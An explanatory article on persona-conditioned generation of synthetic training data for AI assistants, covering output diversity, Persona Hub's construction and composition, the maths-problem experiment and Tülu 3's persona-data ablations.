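# Persona-conditioned generation of synthetic prompts and training conversations

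## What it means to condition a generator on a persona

In persona-conditioned generation, a developer puts a description of a person into a language model's prompt and asks for something this person might write, or might want from an assistant. The description, or persona, can be two words long ("a musician") or a full profile with age, job, home town and opinions. The model that writes the text is called the generator. Developers of AI assistants use the technique mostly to make training data. They need very large numbers of varied requests and conversations, and using a new persona each time is an easy way to make every prompt different. Different prompts do not guarantee different outputs, however, and much of the research on the subject examines how far variety in the prompts leads to variety in the outputs.

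### Why assistants learn from machine-written requests

A language model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on two kinds of example. One kind, used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is a prompt paired with a good response. SFT raises the probability the model assigns to each word of the response, given the prompt, so the model learns to imitate the examples.

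Each example in preference data is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for training on this data, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference.

Both kinds of data start from prompts, and hiring people to write prompts or compare responses costs money. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the labour cost of one human preference example at about $1.30, and the cost of a synthetic example of a helpful conversation at roughly one cent. Their pipeline draws a persona from Persona Hub, a large collection that a model derived from web text. A small generator then writes a conversation of one to three turns with two candidate final answers, and a larger model votes 32 times on which answer is better. Writing about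 214,000 conversations cost about $16, while judging the half that survived filtering cost over $1,000.

At every budget from $100 to $1,000, the synthetic data matched or beat the human data for training models of seven to eight billion parameters. But most of the gain came within the first few hundred dollars. Banerjee and colleagues suspect this is because they used a single small generator, since each further example from it plausibly adds less that is new. Because generating many examples is so cheap, the harder problem is making later examples differ from earlier ones.

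### Why one instruction keeps producing the same text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it computes for every token in its vocabulary. The same instruction gives the same probabilities for the first token on every run, so runs differ only because of the random draw. If a few tokens hold most of the probability, the outputs look alike. When Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, the vast majority of the answers were Valparaíso, Chile (*Sampling More, Getting Less*, 2026).

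Raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities before each token is drawn, is a poor remedy. Unusual but sensible tokens are ranked among nonsensical ones, so a flatter distribution makes both more likely. A strict cut-off keeps the text sensible but discards good options at each step, and these losses multiply. If a cut-off keeps 80 per cent of the sensible continuations at each of ten steps, only about 11 per cent of the sensible texts can still be generated.

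Part of the lopsidedness comes from the training that makes a model into an assistant. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to the people who rate responses and who tend to favour familiar-sounding text. In their model, training on such ratings changes the probabilities of equally good responses as follows:

p(trained) ∝ p(base)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is how strongly raters prefer typical text, and β is how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which sharpens the distribution. With γ = 2, a joke that was twice as likely as another equally good joke becomes four times as likely. From 6,874 pairs of responses rated equally correct, Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. The more typical of two equally correct responses may also have been clearer, so some of this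 "bias" may be sound judgement.

SFT can narrow outputs too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through their training stages on 15 tasks. One line of models, which learned from the outputs of two teacher models, lost 62 per cent of its variety in meaning at the SFT stage. A line with more mixed data lost 38 per cent at SFT and another 23 per cent at DPO. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so not all of the loss is damage. In generated data, the effect shows up as missing topics. In *BARE* (2025), 500 newsgroup posts from an instruction-trained Llama model covered 14 of 20 topics, while the base version reached 19.

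How severe the repetition is depends on how it is measured. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared them by embedding similarity, which is how close two texts are when a model represents them as vectors of numbers. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses exceeded 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same request share topic, length and tone anyway. Even answers that express different ideas have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

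Schaeffer and colleagues also counted content directly, without embeddings, and still found heavy concentration. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 604 used a river. They had no usable human sample, so human metaphors may be concentrated too. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) did compare models with people and found that model text clusters more tightly in all 13 languages tested. The human rate hardly matters, though, to a developer who wants 750 different metaphors. Model output is not always narrower than the target. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more varied text than the target on some datasets.

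### Seed examples, topic lists and personas

If repeating an instruction produces much the same text, the developer has to vary the instruction. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan et al., 2024), which introduced Persona Hub, distinguishes three ways to do this. The developer can show the generator existing examples and ask for new ones like them, but then most of the variety comes from the examples, and few developers have many. The developer can also work through a list of topics or concepts. Such a list is feasible for a bounded field like mathematics but very hard to complete for everything people might ask. Or the developer can add a persona, which fits almost any instruction because, for almost any request, there is some kind of person who would make it.

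One example is the instruction "Create a math problem". Without a persona, every run starts from the same four words. With "a moving company driver" added, the generator writes a problem about whether a driver will need to refuel during three deliveries of 50, 70 and 80 miles, in a truck that does 20 miles per gallon and has a 15-gallon tank. With a chemical kinetics researcher, the problem is to find how long the concentration of a compound that decays at a fixed rate takes to fall to a quarter. The driver persona mostly changes the setting of some simple arithmetic, while the researcher persona also changes the mathematics, since the solution now needs a logarithm.

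The three methods combine easily. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, put a persona and a sample conversation in the same prompt and tell the model not to copy the sample's topic.

Dialogue research used personas before 2024, but for a different purpose. In PersonaChat (2018), a persona was a few sentences about a speaker, and the goal was a chatbot that talked consistently and engagingly. *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models* (Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) expanded PersonaChat into Synthetic-Persona-Chat, a generated dataset with 5,000 user personas and 20,000 dialogues. A generator wrote candidate conversations between two users, and a second set of prompts filtered out those that contradicted a user's profile, such as one in which a vegetarian says they love steak.

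### Diversity and coverage

A dataset's diversity and coverage are easy to confuse. Diversity is how much its items differ from one another, in wording or content. Coverage is how much of a stated target range, such as the requests real users make, the dataset includes.

A dataset can score higher on a common measure of diversity, the effective number of kinds, while covering fewer of the kinds of request that users make. Suppose that users of an assistant make ten kinds of request. Dataset A has 100 prompts spread evenly over eight kinds, but users never make four of these, so it covers only four of the ten. Dataset B covers all ten, with 91 prompts of one kind and one prompt of each of the other nine. The effective number of kinds is 8 for A but only about 1.6 for B, because the measure gives little weight to B's rare kinds.

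Datasets like A also occur in practice. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared 1,851 model-written questions for a university question-answering system with 322 that students had asked. The synthetic questions drew on 165 sources and the students' questions on only 53, but no synthetic question was about the academic calendar, the subject of 7.5 per cent of the students' questions. Equalizing the sizes of the two sets did not close the gap between the categories.

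*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) measured coverage against a different target, a systematic breakdown of each subject into topics and subtopics. Real datasets almost always covered less of it than the synthetic ones did. A coverage figure therefore means little unless whoever reports it states and justifies the target.

For training, coverage is arguably more important than diversity. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues that a prompt from a region the data have not yet reached can supply new information about the task, whereas another copy of a known prompt and answer supplies none. The paper presents this as a case for diversity over volume, but strictly it is a case for coverage, because dataset A's four useless kinds of prompt would raise the diversity score without improving the assistant.

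### How much variety a persona can add

Entropy, written H, measures in bits how unpredictable an output is. Four equally likely outputs have an entropy of 2 bits, eight have 3, and the effective number of kinds is 2 to the power of H. Let X be the output and P the persona, drawn at random for each prompt. Then

H(X) = H(X|P) + I(X;P)

H(X) is the variety of the whole dataset. H(X|P) is the average variety among outputs for the same persona. I(X;P), the mutual information, is how much knowing the persona reduces uncertainty about the output. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov et al., 2024) uses the identity H(X) = H(X|P) + I(X;P), with the whole prompt in place of P, to separate variety due to the prompts from variety due to the model. It computes entropy from the similarities between texts, so two near-paraphrases count as little more than one item. Entropy over exact strings would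 treat every rewording as new. For this reason, X in the following invented cases is the kind of maths problem, not its wording.

| Case | H(X\|P) | I(X;P) | H(X) | Effective kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona, four kinds equally likely | – | – | 2 bits | 4 |
| Personas present, but without effect on the output | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits | 4 |
| Two personas, each always giving its own one kind | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 |
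| Eight personas, each giving two kinds of its own | 1 bit | 3 bits | 4 bits | 16 |

Personas add no variety, however many there are, if the output does not depend on them. Even if it does, the total variety can fall below what the generator produces without personas, as it does with the two rigid personas, because each persona may narrow the output more than the differences between personas widen it. The size of the collection sets only an upper limit on what those differences can add, about 10 bits for a thousand equally frequent personas. The identity does not guarantee a gain, so a claim that personas add variety needs a no-persona control, which is data generated in the same way but without the persona.

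Weak dependence on the persona is a practical problem. Banerjee and colleagues report that their generator tended to reuse a few templates "regardless of assigned persona". They discarded every text containing a five-word sequence that occurred in more than 5 per cent of the documents, which removed many of the helpfulness conversations. One discarded conversation opens with "I've been thinking a lot about politics", while one they kept starts with the same first six words and goes on to digital platforms.

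The other term can also change. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a single fixed persona, a poet known for startling imagery who avoids clichés, on requests for metaphors. With only one persona, I(X;P) is zero by definition, yet an embedding-based count of the directions in which one model's responses vary rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of distinct ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not a statistically significant change. The persona also includes an instruction to avoid clichés, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the poet from the effect of that instruction.

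### Seed, voice and stand-in

Personas do different jobs in different pipelines, and a mistaken picture of a social group does different harm in each.

A persona can be the seed of a prompt. The generator reads "a retired farmer" and writes one request, after which the persona is no longer needed. If every retired farmer asks about tractors, the requests are still usable, and an assistant can still learn from good answers to them. But the data will lack the farmer's questions about tax, telephones and medication. Prompts from another source can fill this gap in coverage.

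In other pipelines, the persona defines a simulated user, a model that plays the human side of a conversation with an assistant. The persona then has to shape how the user phrases things, objects and misunderstands over several turns. If the generator plays all old people as baffled by technology, an assistant trained on these conversations may learn to talk down to old people who understand it. Adding more topics would not fix this, because the problem is how the simulated users behave.

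The pipeline of Banerjee and colleagues is a borderline case between these two uses. The persona appears in the prompt for the opening message, but the prompts for later user turns contain only the conversation so far and a sample for style, so persona details that the opening message doesn't reveal can't influence those turns.

Finally, a persona can stand in for a real person's opinion or judgement, as when a model answers a survey question as a voter of a certain age and party. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) treats such simulated surveys as a separate practice from making training data. The two overlap when a persona picks the better of two responses and the choice becomes preference data. In both cases the persona's answer is itself the data, so a mistake about the group makes the data wrong. Flattening, which means simulating a group's members as more alike than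 they are, would do limited damage to a list of prompts but would falsify a record of what the group thinks.

The only real check on a stand-in is to compare it with people. Zhang and colleagues did this with simulated conversations in which one side tries to persuade the other to donate money. When they asked the models for several possible responses with probabilities instead of one response, the simulated donations came much closer to the amounts people gave.

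## Persona Hub: a billion personas drawn from web text

A developer who wants a new persona for every synthetic prompt soon needs more personas than anyone could write by hand. Ge and colleagues at Tencent's AI lab had language models write them from ordinary web pages. Their collection, Persona Hub, holds 1,015,863,523 personas, equal to about 13 per cent of the world's population. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes a larger collection of 8.3 billion persona records, but developers still use Persona Hub to generate training data. For instance, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports using it to generate about 230 million tokens of maths text for the open OLMo 2 models.

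### From web pages to personas

The construction begins with a step called Text-to-Persona, in which a model describes who is likely to read, write, like or dislike a given web page. For a clinical guideline on injections for children, it describes a pediatric nurse who gives the injections and looks after the children's safety and comfort. For a poll about mobile battle games, it describes a gaming enthusiast who enjoys them. Ge and colleagues ran this step on RedPajama v2, an open collection of web text.

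Persona Hub prompts the model to make each persona as specific as possible. A passage about attention, a component of modern neural networks, yields "a machine learning researcher focused on neural network architectures and attention mechanisms" rather than just "a computer scientist". A detailed textbook page also tends to produce a detailed persona.

Ge and colleagues added a step called Persona-to-Persona to cover people who seldom write web pages or appear in them, such as children, beggars and behind-the-scenes film crew. A model reads an existing persona and names people in a close relationship with that person. For the nurse, it names a child with a chronic illness who depends on her, a colleague who supports young patients, and a sales representative who supplies the clinic. For a shelter worker, it names a beggar.

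Ge and colleagues repeated this expansion six times for each persona that came from a web page, citing the theory that about six links of acquaintance connect any two people. They do not report how many relations each round added. If each persona led to three more, six rounds would produce 1,092 new personas from one nurse, so Persona-to-Persona could easily account for most of the collection.

The six-links theory is about real acquaintances, but here a model generates each one. Starting from a nurse, the model generates people it associates with nurses, so a child it generates is a patient. Some descriptions show traces of this process. For example, a senior software engineer urges "the undergraduate" to think about what their algorithms do to society, with no indication of who the undergraduate is.

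The two steps produced billions of personas, many of them nearly the same, and Ge and colleagues removed the repeats with two filters. One filter compares words. For two descriptions with word sets A and B, it uses the measure

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in the two together. Computing this for every pair would take far too long. A technique called MinHash therefore reduces each description to 128 numbers, chosen so that the share of matching numbers estimates J. If J reaches 0.9, the filter treats the two descriptions as duplicates.

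This filter keeps many near-duplicates when the texts are only one or two sentences long. For example, the invented personas "a retired teacher who collects old maps of Scotland" and "a retired teacher who collects old maps of Ireland" share eight of their ten distinct words, so J is 0.8 and both stay. When two descriptions differ by a single swapped word, J reaches 0.9 only if each has at least 19 different words.

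The other filter compares meaning and discards personas whose embedding similarity to another exceeds 0.9. Whether it would remove one of the two map collectors depends on the embedding model. Ge and colleagues point out that a developer who needs only a million personas could set a stricter limit, such as 0.5.

A count of personas depends heavily on such choices. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk (2026), in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization*, pooled about 40 million descriptions from four public sources, including Persona Hub. A word filter at 0.9 left 4.2 million, and an embedding filter at 0.9, using a different embedding model, left about one million. Because the pool mixed several collections, the drop does not measure how repetitive Persona Hub itself is.

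Outside researchers cannot measure that for the full billion, because Tencent has published only part of its work. In June 2024 it released 200,000 personas and 175,000 examples generated from personas, including 50,000 maths problems and 50,000 user prompts. In February 2025 it added 370 million "expert personas", descriptions of people with unusual expertise and skills. The project's code repository, Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024), carries a warning that the released data may contain inaccuracies, unsafe content or biases.

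### Three forms of prompt, and one musician

Ge and colleagues use three forms of prompt to turn a persona into data. The zero-shot form contains only an instruction and a persona, such as "create a challenging math problem" and "a chemical kinetics researcher". The few-shot form adds example problems, which keeps the output closer to the kind of problem the developer wants. In the persona-enhanced few-shot form, each example also has its own persona, to show how a problem can relate to a persona. One such example pairs a volleyball player who believes that volleyball takes more skill than soccer with a problem about the vector spaces of strategies in the two sports. This form takes more work because it requires first deriving a persona for every example.

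One persona in the paper is a musician interested in audio processing. When prompted for a maths problem with this persona, the generator produces one about finding the period of a sound made of two sine waves, at 440 and 660 cycles per second. The largest whole number that divides both frequencies is 220, so the signal repeats every 1/220 of a second. Both the setting and the mathematics of the problem come from the persona.

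For the same musician, the generator also writes a logic puzzle about five loudspeakers spaced evenly around a circle. Speaker A is directly opposite speaker D, and the solver must name the speaker opposite B. The subject fits the persona, but the puzzle is unusable because no two speakers in an evenly spaced ring of five are directly opposite each other.

To get a user prompt, the developer asks the generator to guess what this person might ask an AI assistant to do. For the musician, the generator writes a believable but rather orderly request for a brief explanation of low-pass, high-pass, band-pass and notch filters, with examples of how to use each creatively in music production.

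Ge and colleagues also made user prompts with the persona-enhanced form. They took their examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and had a model infer a persona for each. For example, when a user had asked whether the world's population could stand on Jeju Island, the model inferred a curious, analytical person who likes "what if" questions. Ge and colleagues write that these prompts resemble real users' requests more closely than zero-shot ones do, but they report no measurement of this.

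A conversation starts from such a prompt. A model answers the musician's question about filters, then a model writes the musician's next message, and this repeats for as many turns as the developer wants. The musician might then ask how to remove a hum from a guitar recording. Ge and colleagues describe this step in one sentence and show no finished conversation. They also don't specify whether the persona stays in the prompt after the opening message. As a variant, they suggest simulating a conversation between two people by giving each of two models a persona.

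The developer can set the topic and difficulty separately from the persona. With a linguist as the persona, a plain request for a maths problem produces a question about how many of 100 conversations contain "How are you?" or "Thank you". A request for a geometry problem produces a question about spacing eight people around a table at a language conference. Both are standard school exercises that use linguistics only as a setting.

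Mathematician personas more readily yield harder math problems. For example, a persona described as a professor of group theory, with subgroups, isomorphisms and automorphisms also listed, leads to a problem about the automorphisms of a symmetric group. A description like this is close to a topic-list entry with a job title added, so a topic list might have worked as well.

### A million maths problems

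Ge and colleagues tested the method as a source of training data only in mathematics. They drew 1.09 million personas from the collection and had GPT-4 write one problem for each, using the zero-shot form. The solutions came from gpt-4o. They held back 20,000 problems for testing and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on the remaining 1.07 million. They measured its accuracy on held-out synthetic problems and on MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 school-competition problems. None of the training data came from MATH.

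| Model | Synthetic test (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned on persona problems | 79.4 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 72.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 77.2 | 59.7 |
| gpt-4-turbo (April 2024) | 88.1 | 73.4 |
| gpt-4o | 91.2 | 76.6 |

The fine-tuned model beat the standard assistant version of the same model by about 15 points on MATH, although their answers may have been checked in slightly different ways. It also matched the preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo (64.3 and 64.5 per cent), which was impressive for a model of its size in 2024.

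The benchmark now does little to distinguish between models. In January 2026 the leading model on Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a 500-problem subset of MATH, scored 96.4 per cent. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates that even models with 13 billion parameters can now reach about 94 per cent on MATH's hardest level. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports on frontier models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no MATH-500 score.

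It is unclear how much of the 2024 gain came from personas, because Ge and colleagues had no control without them. To measure what the personas added, they could have had GPT-4 write a million problems without personas, or from a list of mathematical topics, then had gpt-4o solve them and trained Qwen2-7B on the results. The gain may have come as much from the number of problems, or from gpt-4o. A small model that imitates a million worked solutions by a much stronger one can be expected to improve at mathematics even if the problems are fairly similar.

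The best evidence that the personas helped is that accuracy on MATH kept rising as Ge and colleagues trained on larger shares of the problems. If the personas had kept producing the same few exercises, accuracy should have leveled off early. But problems written without personas would also have raised accuracy for a while. Researchers would need to train on increasing amounts of those problems too, to see whether they stop helping sooner and at what point.

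The quality of the problems is also somewhat uncertain. Two maths experts examined 200 of the harder ones and judged 7 (3.5 per cent) invalid, for example because a condition was missing or contradicted another. With so small a sample, the true rate among the harder problems could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 7 per cent. One of the examples printed in the paper would fail the same check, because it asks for the area of the region enclosed by f(x) = 2x + 3 and g(x) = −x + 5, which are straight lines that cross once and so enclose no region.

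The experts judged only the problems, but the synthetic test set gives some indication of how reliable the solutions are. Ge and colleagues collected three solutions to each of the 20,000 problems, two from gpt-4o using different methods and one from GPT-4 Turbo. To make the answers more reliable, they kept only the 11,600 problems for which at least two solutions agreed. No two solutions agreed for the other 42 per cent.

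Some of these mismatches may be harmless, such as when a problem asks for a proof or the model comparing the answers failed to match two equal ones. Where the answers really differ, at most one can be right. The training problems went through no such filter, so the model probably trained on a fair number of wrong answers, though it still improved.

Ge and colleagues also used personas to generate logic puzzles, user prompts, encyclopaedic articles, game characters and software tools, but they only showed examples of these and trained no model on them. Mathematics is a slightly awkward choice for the only training test, because a list of topics could serve the same purpose as personas there.

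### How different the problems are

In another experiment, Ge and colleagues measured how much the choice of persona changes the resulting problem. They sampled 100 pairs of personas at each of three embedding similarities (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and had a model write one problem per persona. The model ran at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token, so any difference between two problems comes from the personas.

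Similar personas tended to produce similar problems, though the problems generally resembled each other less than the personas did. The problems became more similar when the prompt also required them to be about finance and probability. A persona therefore adds less variety when the developer has already fixed the subject.

The hardest case is a pair of personas with a similarity of 0.9, which is about as alike as two personas in the collection can be, since the embedding filter removes anything above that. Ge and colleagues tried such pairs with gpt-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and with both models most pairs of problems had similarities between 0.6 and 0.75. They conclude that Persona Hub can ensure diversity "even at a billion scale".

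The experiment shows that the generator responds to the persona. Without one, a model at temperature 0 would return the same problem every time, for a similarity of 1. But this baseline is easy to beat, because almost any change to the prompt would make the problems differ. Developers also normally generate at higher temperatures, where outputs vary even without a persona. Replacing the persona with a random noun would have been a more informative comparison.

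Similarity scores of 0.9 between two personas and 0.7 between two problems are also probably not comparable, because a persona is only a sentence or two, while a problem has names, quantities and a story. Two problems can score as fairly different because one features a nurse and the other a driver, even if both require adding three distances and comparing the sum with a limit. The score would then reflect a difference in setting, but a model learning mathematics needs problems that differ in their mathematics.

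A sample of 100 pairs cannot support the claim about a billion problems. A billion problems form about 5 × 10^17 pairs. If one pair in a billion were near-duplicates, each problem would have one near-duplicate on average. A sample of 100 cannot detect so low a rate, because the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent even if none of the sampled pairs were near-duplicates.

### Personas as compressed knowledge

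Ge and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why personas should work for almost any kind of text. The public web holds roughly 10^14 tokens, written by people who each recorded some of what they knew. Persona Hub describes a billion such people in roughly 10^10 tokens, about ten per person. Ge and colleagues therefore call the collection a compressed form of the world's knowledge, ten thousand times smaller than the web text. A developer decompresses it by giving a language model a persona and asking for something that person would write.

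In the strongest form of the argument, a ten-token persona of a nurse does not need to contain what a nurse knows, because the language model has already learned a great deal of nursing from the web. When asked a general question, the model gives the most typical answer and leaves most of what it has learned unused. A persona leads it to use the part of that knowledge that fits the persona. Text-to-Persona can make a persona from any page, so every subject on the web should have at least one persona that leads to it, without anyone having to list the subjects.

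Ge and colleagues expect that developers could one day extract nearly everything a model has learned, with enough personas and with models that make fewer things up. They warn that competitors could copy a leading model this way, and present their own maths result as a first demonstration.

The argument is convincing as an account of how personas steer a generator. One Persona Hub persona, a horticulturist interested in native Australian plants, leads to an article about growing drought-resistant species such as eucalyptus and kangaroo paw. A request for an article without a persona would be unlikely to produce one on that topic.

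Reducing a web text to a persona differs from ordinary compression, in which the short form and the decoder together reproduce the original. Choosing one of a billion personas supplies at most log₂(10⁹), or about 30 bits, of information. The model has to supply the rest of the text, so it cannot recover anything it never learned. One source text in the paper announces a supposed room-temperature superconductor called LK-99 and attributes its behaviour to a 0.48 per cent shrinkage in volume. The persona derived from it is a physicist who follows research on LK-99 and superconductivity. A model trained before the announcement could write about superconductors for this physicist but could not recover the 0.48 per cent figure.

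Researchers could test this idea directly by taking pages from a model's training data, deriving personas from them, having the model write as those personas, and counting how many facts from the pages reappear. Ge and colleagues did not try this.

Even a good result would show only that the personas cover what people publish on the web, which differs from what they ask an assistant. Someone who wants help writing a tactful message to a landlord probably hasn't written about it online. A persona derived from another page might still lead to that request, but the way Persona Hub is built doesn't ensure it.

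### Who is in the collection

Whether the personas resemble the world's people hardly matters for generating varied maths problems, but it would matter a great deal for other uses that Ge and colleagues propose. They suggest that companies could simulate how different customers would react to a new product, and that governments could predict the public's response to a new law. They did not check whether the billion personas match any real population in age, occupation, country or anything else.

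The way Persona Hub was built gives little reason to expect its personas to match the world's population. Text-to-Persona samples web pages, so a subject with many pages gets many personas, however few people it concerns. The filters then delete personas that are too similar, although a representative sample would have to include common kinds of people many times. The figure of 13 per cent of the world's population therefore only compares the number of personas with the number of people, and doesn't describe a sample of them.

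Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed look at Persona Hub's contents in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, which used the 200,000 released personas to study models' political answers. They grouped the persona descriptions by embedding similarity into 15 themes and named each theme after its typical words.

| Theme | Share (%) | Typical words |
|---|---|---|
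| History | 11.5 | historian, local, resident |
| Political | 11.1 | law, officer, military |
| Parent | 10.9 | health, medical, child |
| Business | 8.9 | owner, manager, financial |
| Sports | 8.9 | football, fan, coach |
| Software | 8.1 | developer, data, engineer |
| Music | 6.0 | musician, rock, singer |
| Film | 5.4 | actor, director, fan |
| Art | 5.2 | artist, designer, fashion |
| Literature | 4.9 | writer, author, fiction |
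| Farmer | 4.6 | food, restaurant, chef |
| Student | 4.5 | school, professor, teacher |
| Environment | 4.3 | energy, climate, wildlife |
| Travel | 3.6 | guide, car, driver |
| Game | 2.3 | media, influencer |

The themes are not occupations (the typical member of the parent theme, for example, is a parent who works as a doctor), but the list still resembles the contents of the web far more than a census. Music, film, art and literature together make up more than a fifth of the personas. Farmers, who have one of the most common livelihoods in the world, share a theme with chefs and restaurant owners that makes up 4.6 per cent. Bernardelle and colleagues state that the collection does not represent any population. They use it as a stress test, with a wide range of inputs to which a model might react.

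They also ran a language detector over the descriptions and found that 98.35 per cent were in English. The next largest group, simplified Chinese, had 1,086 of the 200,000. Someone described in English may speak another language, as with a Brazilian parent in the set. But a generator that reads an English description will probably write in English unless the prompt asks for another language, and most of the personas probably came from English pages.

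There seems to be no published count of Persona Hub's personas by country or gender. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk report that 52.9 per cent of the personas in their reduced pool are female and 44.2 per cent male. However, a model assigned these genders when it expanded the short descriptions into full profiles, and the pool combines Persona Hub with three other collections.

A model can also assign a gender when it first writes a persona. In Ge and colleagues' printed examples, a textbook passage on linear independence produces a maths enthusiast who is "she", and the LK-99 announcement produces a physicist who is "he". Neither passage, as printed, indicates the reader's gender. A count of genders in the collection would therefore partly measure the model's tendency to assign one gender or the other.

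Studies that use personas often leave it unclear whom the personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas with language models. Only 35 per cent discussed whether their personas were representative, and 43 per cent aimed at an unspecified general population.

Developers who need personas from a particular population have had to adapt the collection. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes a project to generate training text for Indian languages. The project's developers used the expert personas to produce 164.3 million new ones set in India, all in English, and derived another 50,000 in Indian languages directly from Indian web pages. One of the resulting personas is a young software engineer from Bangalore who codes all day and goes to the gym at night. Apart from the name of the city, nothing in the description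 is specific to India.

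## Tülu 3 and PiKa: personas in datasets that train assistants

After Ge and colleagues' maths experiment, two projects, Tülu 3 and PiKa, used Persona Hub to train general assistants. Tülu 3 is a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. PiKa is a dataset that researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Riverside, published in 2025 and revised in 2026. Both projects published ablations, which are experiments that remove one ingredient and measure what changes.

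### Prompts for chosen skills

The developers of Tülu 3 trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models further with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how they listed the skills in which an earlier version lagged and collected public datasets to improve them. To fill the gaps, they had GPT-4o write new prompts for following precise instructions, mathematics and programming. They expected GPT-4o to repeat itself, so they put one of about 250,000 personas from Persona Hub in each generating prompt.

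A precise instruction contains a constraint that a program can check, such as answering in exactly three paragraphs. IFEval, a benchmark for following such instructions, uses 25 types of constraint. Lambert and colleagues wrote one or two example instructions for each type by hand, 33 in all. They then gave GPT-4o a persona, one example and the constraint to include, and asked for a request specific to that persona. For a retired beekeeper, GPT-4o might write a request for advice on preparing hives for winter in exactly three paragraphs. They generated the response with a separate prompt that contained the request but not the persona.

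The maths and coding prompts included no examples. For the harder maths problems, GPT-4o had to make full use of the persona and write something that "only top talents" could solve. Other sets contain grade-school and algebra problems. For code, GPT-4o had to take the role of the persona asking a Python question on the programming forum Stack Overflow. GPT-4o also solved the maths problems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python functions.

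Persona-conditioned generation produced 219,940 maths problems, 34,999 Python questions and 29,980 precise instructions, which together make up 30 per cent of the 939,344 prompts in the Tülu 3 SFT mix. The personas were used only as seeds for generating these prompts.

### Preference pairs from a relaxed constraint

Lambert and colleagues also turned some of the precise instructions into preference data. GPT-4o rewrote a request to remove one of its constraints, and a model's answer to the rewritten version became the rejected response to the original. The beekeeper's rewritten request might no longer mention paragraphs, for example, so a five-paragraph answer would suit it but fail the original. The two responses in each pair differ mainly in whether they obey the constraint, which is what the model should learn to do. The method produced 19,890 pairs.

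These instruction pairs clearly raised the IFEval score and lowered other benchmark scores only slightly. Persona-based preference pairs for maths and code did not improve the skills they targeted and slightly lowered the average score, so Lambert and colleagues left them out. They used the instruction pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for the 70-billion-parameter one.

Tülu 3 also made preference pairs for precise instructions without personas, by adding constraints to existing prompts. About 26,000 of these pairs, with preferred answers checked by a program, raised IFEval by only one point. This doesn't by itself show that personas help, because the two sets of pairs were also made differently. For the set without personas, several models answered the same request and GPT-4o rated the answers, so the rejected answer may have obeyed the constraint and lost for some other reason.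 The relaxed constraint in the persona pairs could therefore explain the whole difference.

### The SFT mix without its persona data

In the main ablation, Lambert and colleagues removed all the persona data from the SFT mix and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model. The scores below are from the SFT stage, before any preference training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | With persona data | Without | Change |
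|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Precise instructions | 72.8 | 53.6 | −19.2 |
| HumanEval | Python | 86.2 | 84.5 | −1.7 |
| HumanEval+ | Python, stricter checks | 81.4 | 79.0 | −2.4 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 31.5 | 30.1 | −1.4 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 76.2 | 76.8 | +0.6 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 62.1 | 62.4 | +0.3 |
| PopQA | Facts about lesser-known subjects | 29.3 | 29.4 | +0.1 |
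| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 46.8 | 48.9 | +2.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | 67.9 | 68.3 | +0.4 |
| DROP | Reading and counting | 61.3 | 62.2 | +0.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | General requests | 12.4 | 13.5 | +1.1 |
| Safety | Refusing harmful requests | 93.1 | 93.9 | +0.8 |
| Average | | 60.1 | 58.6 | −1.5 |

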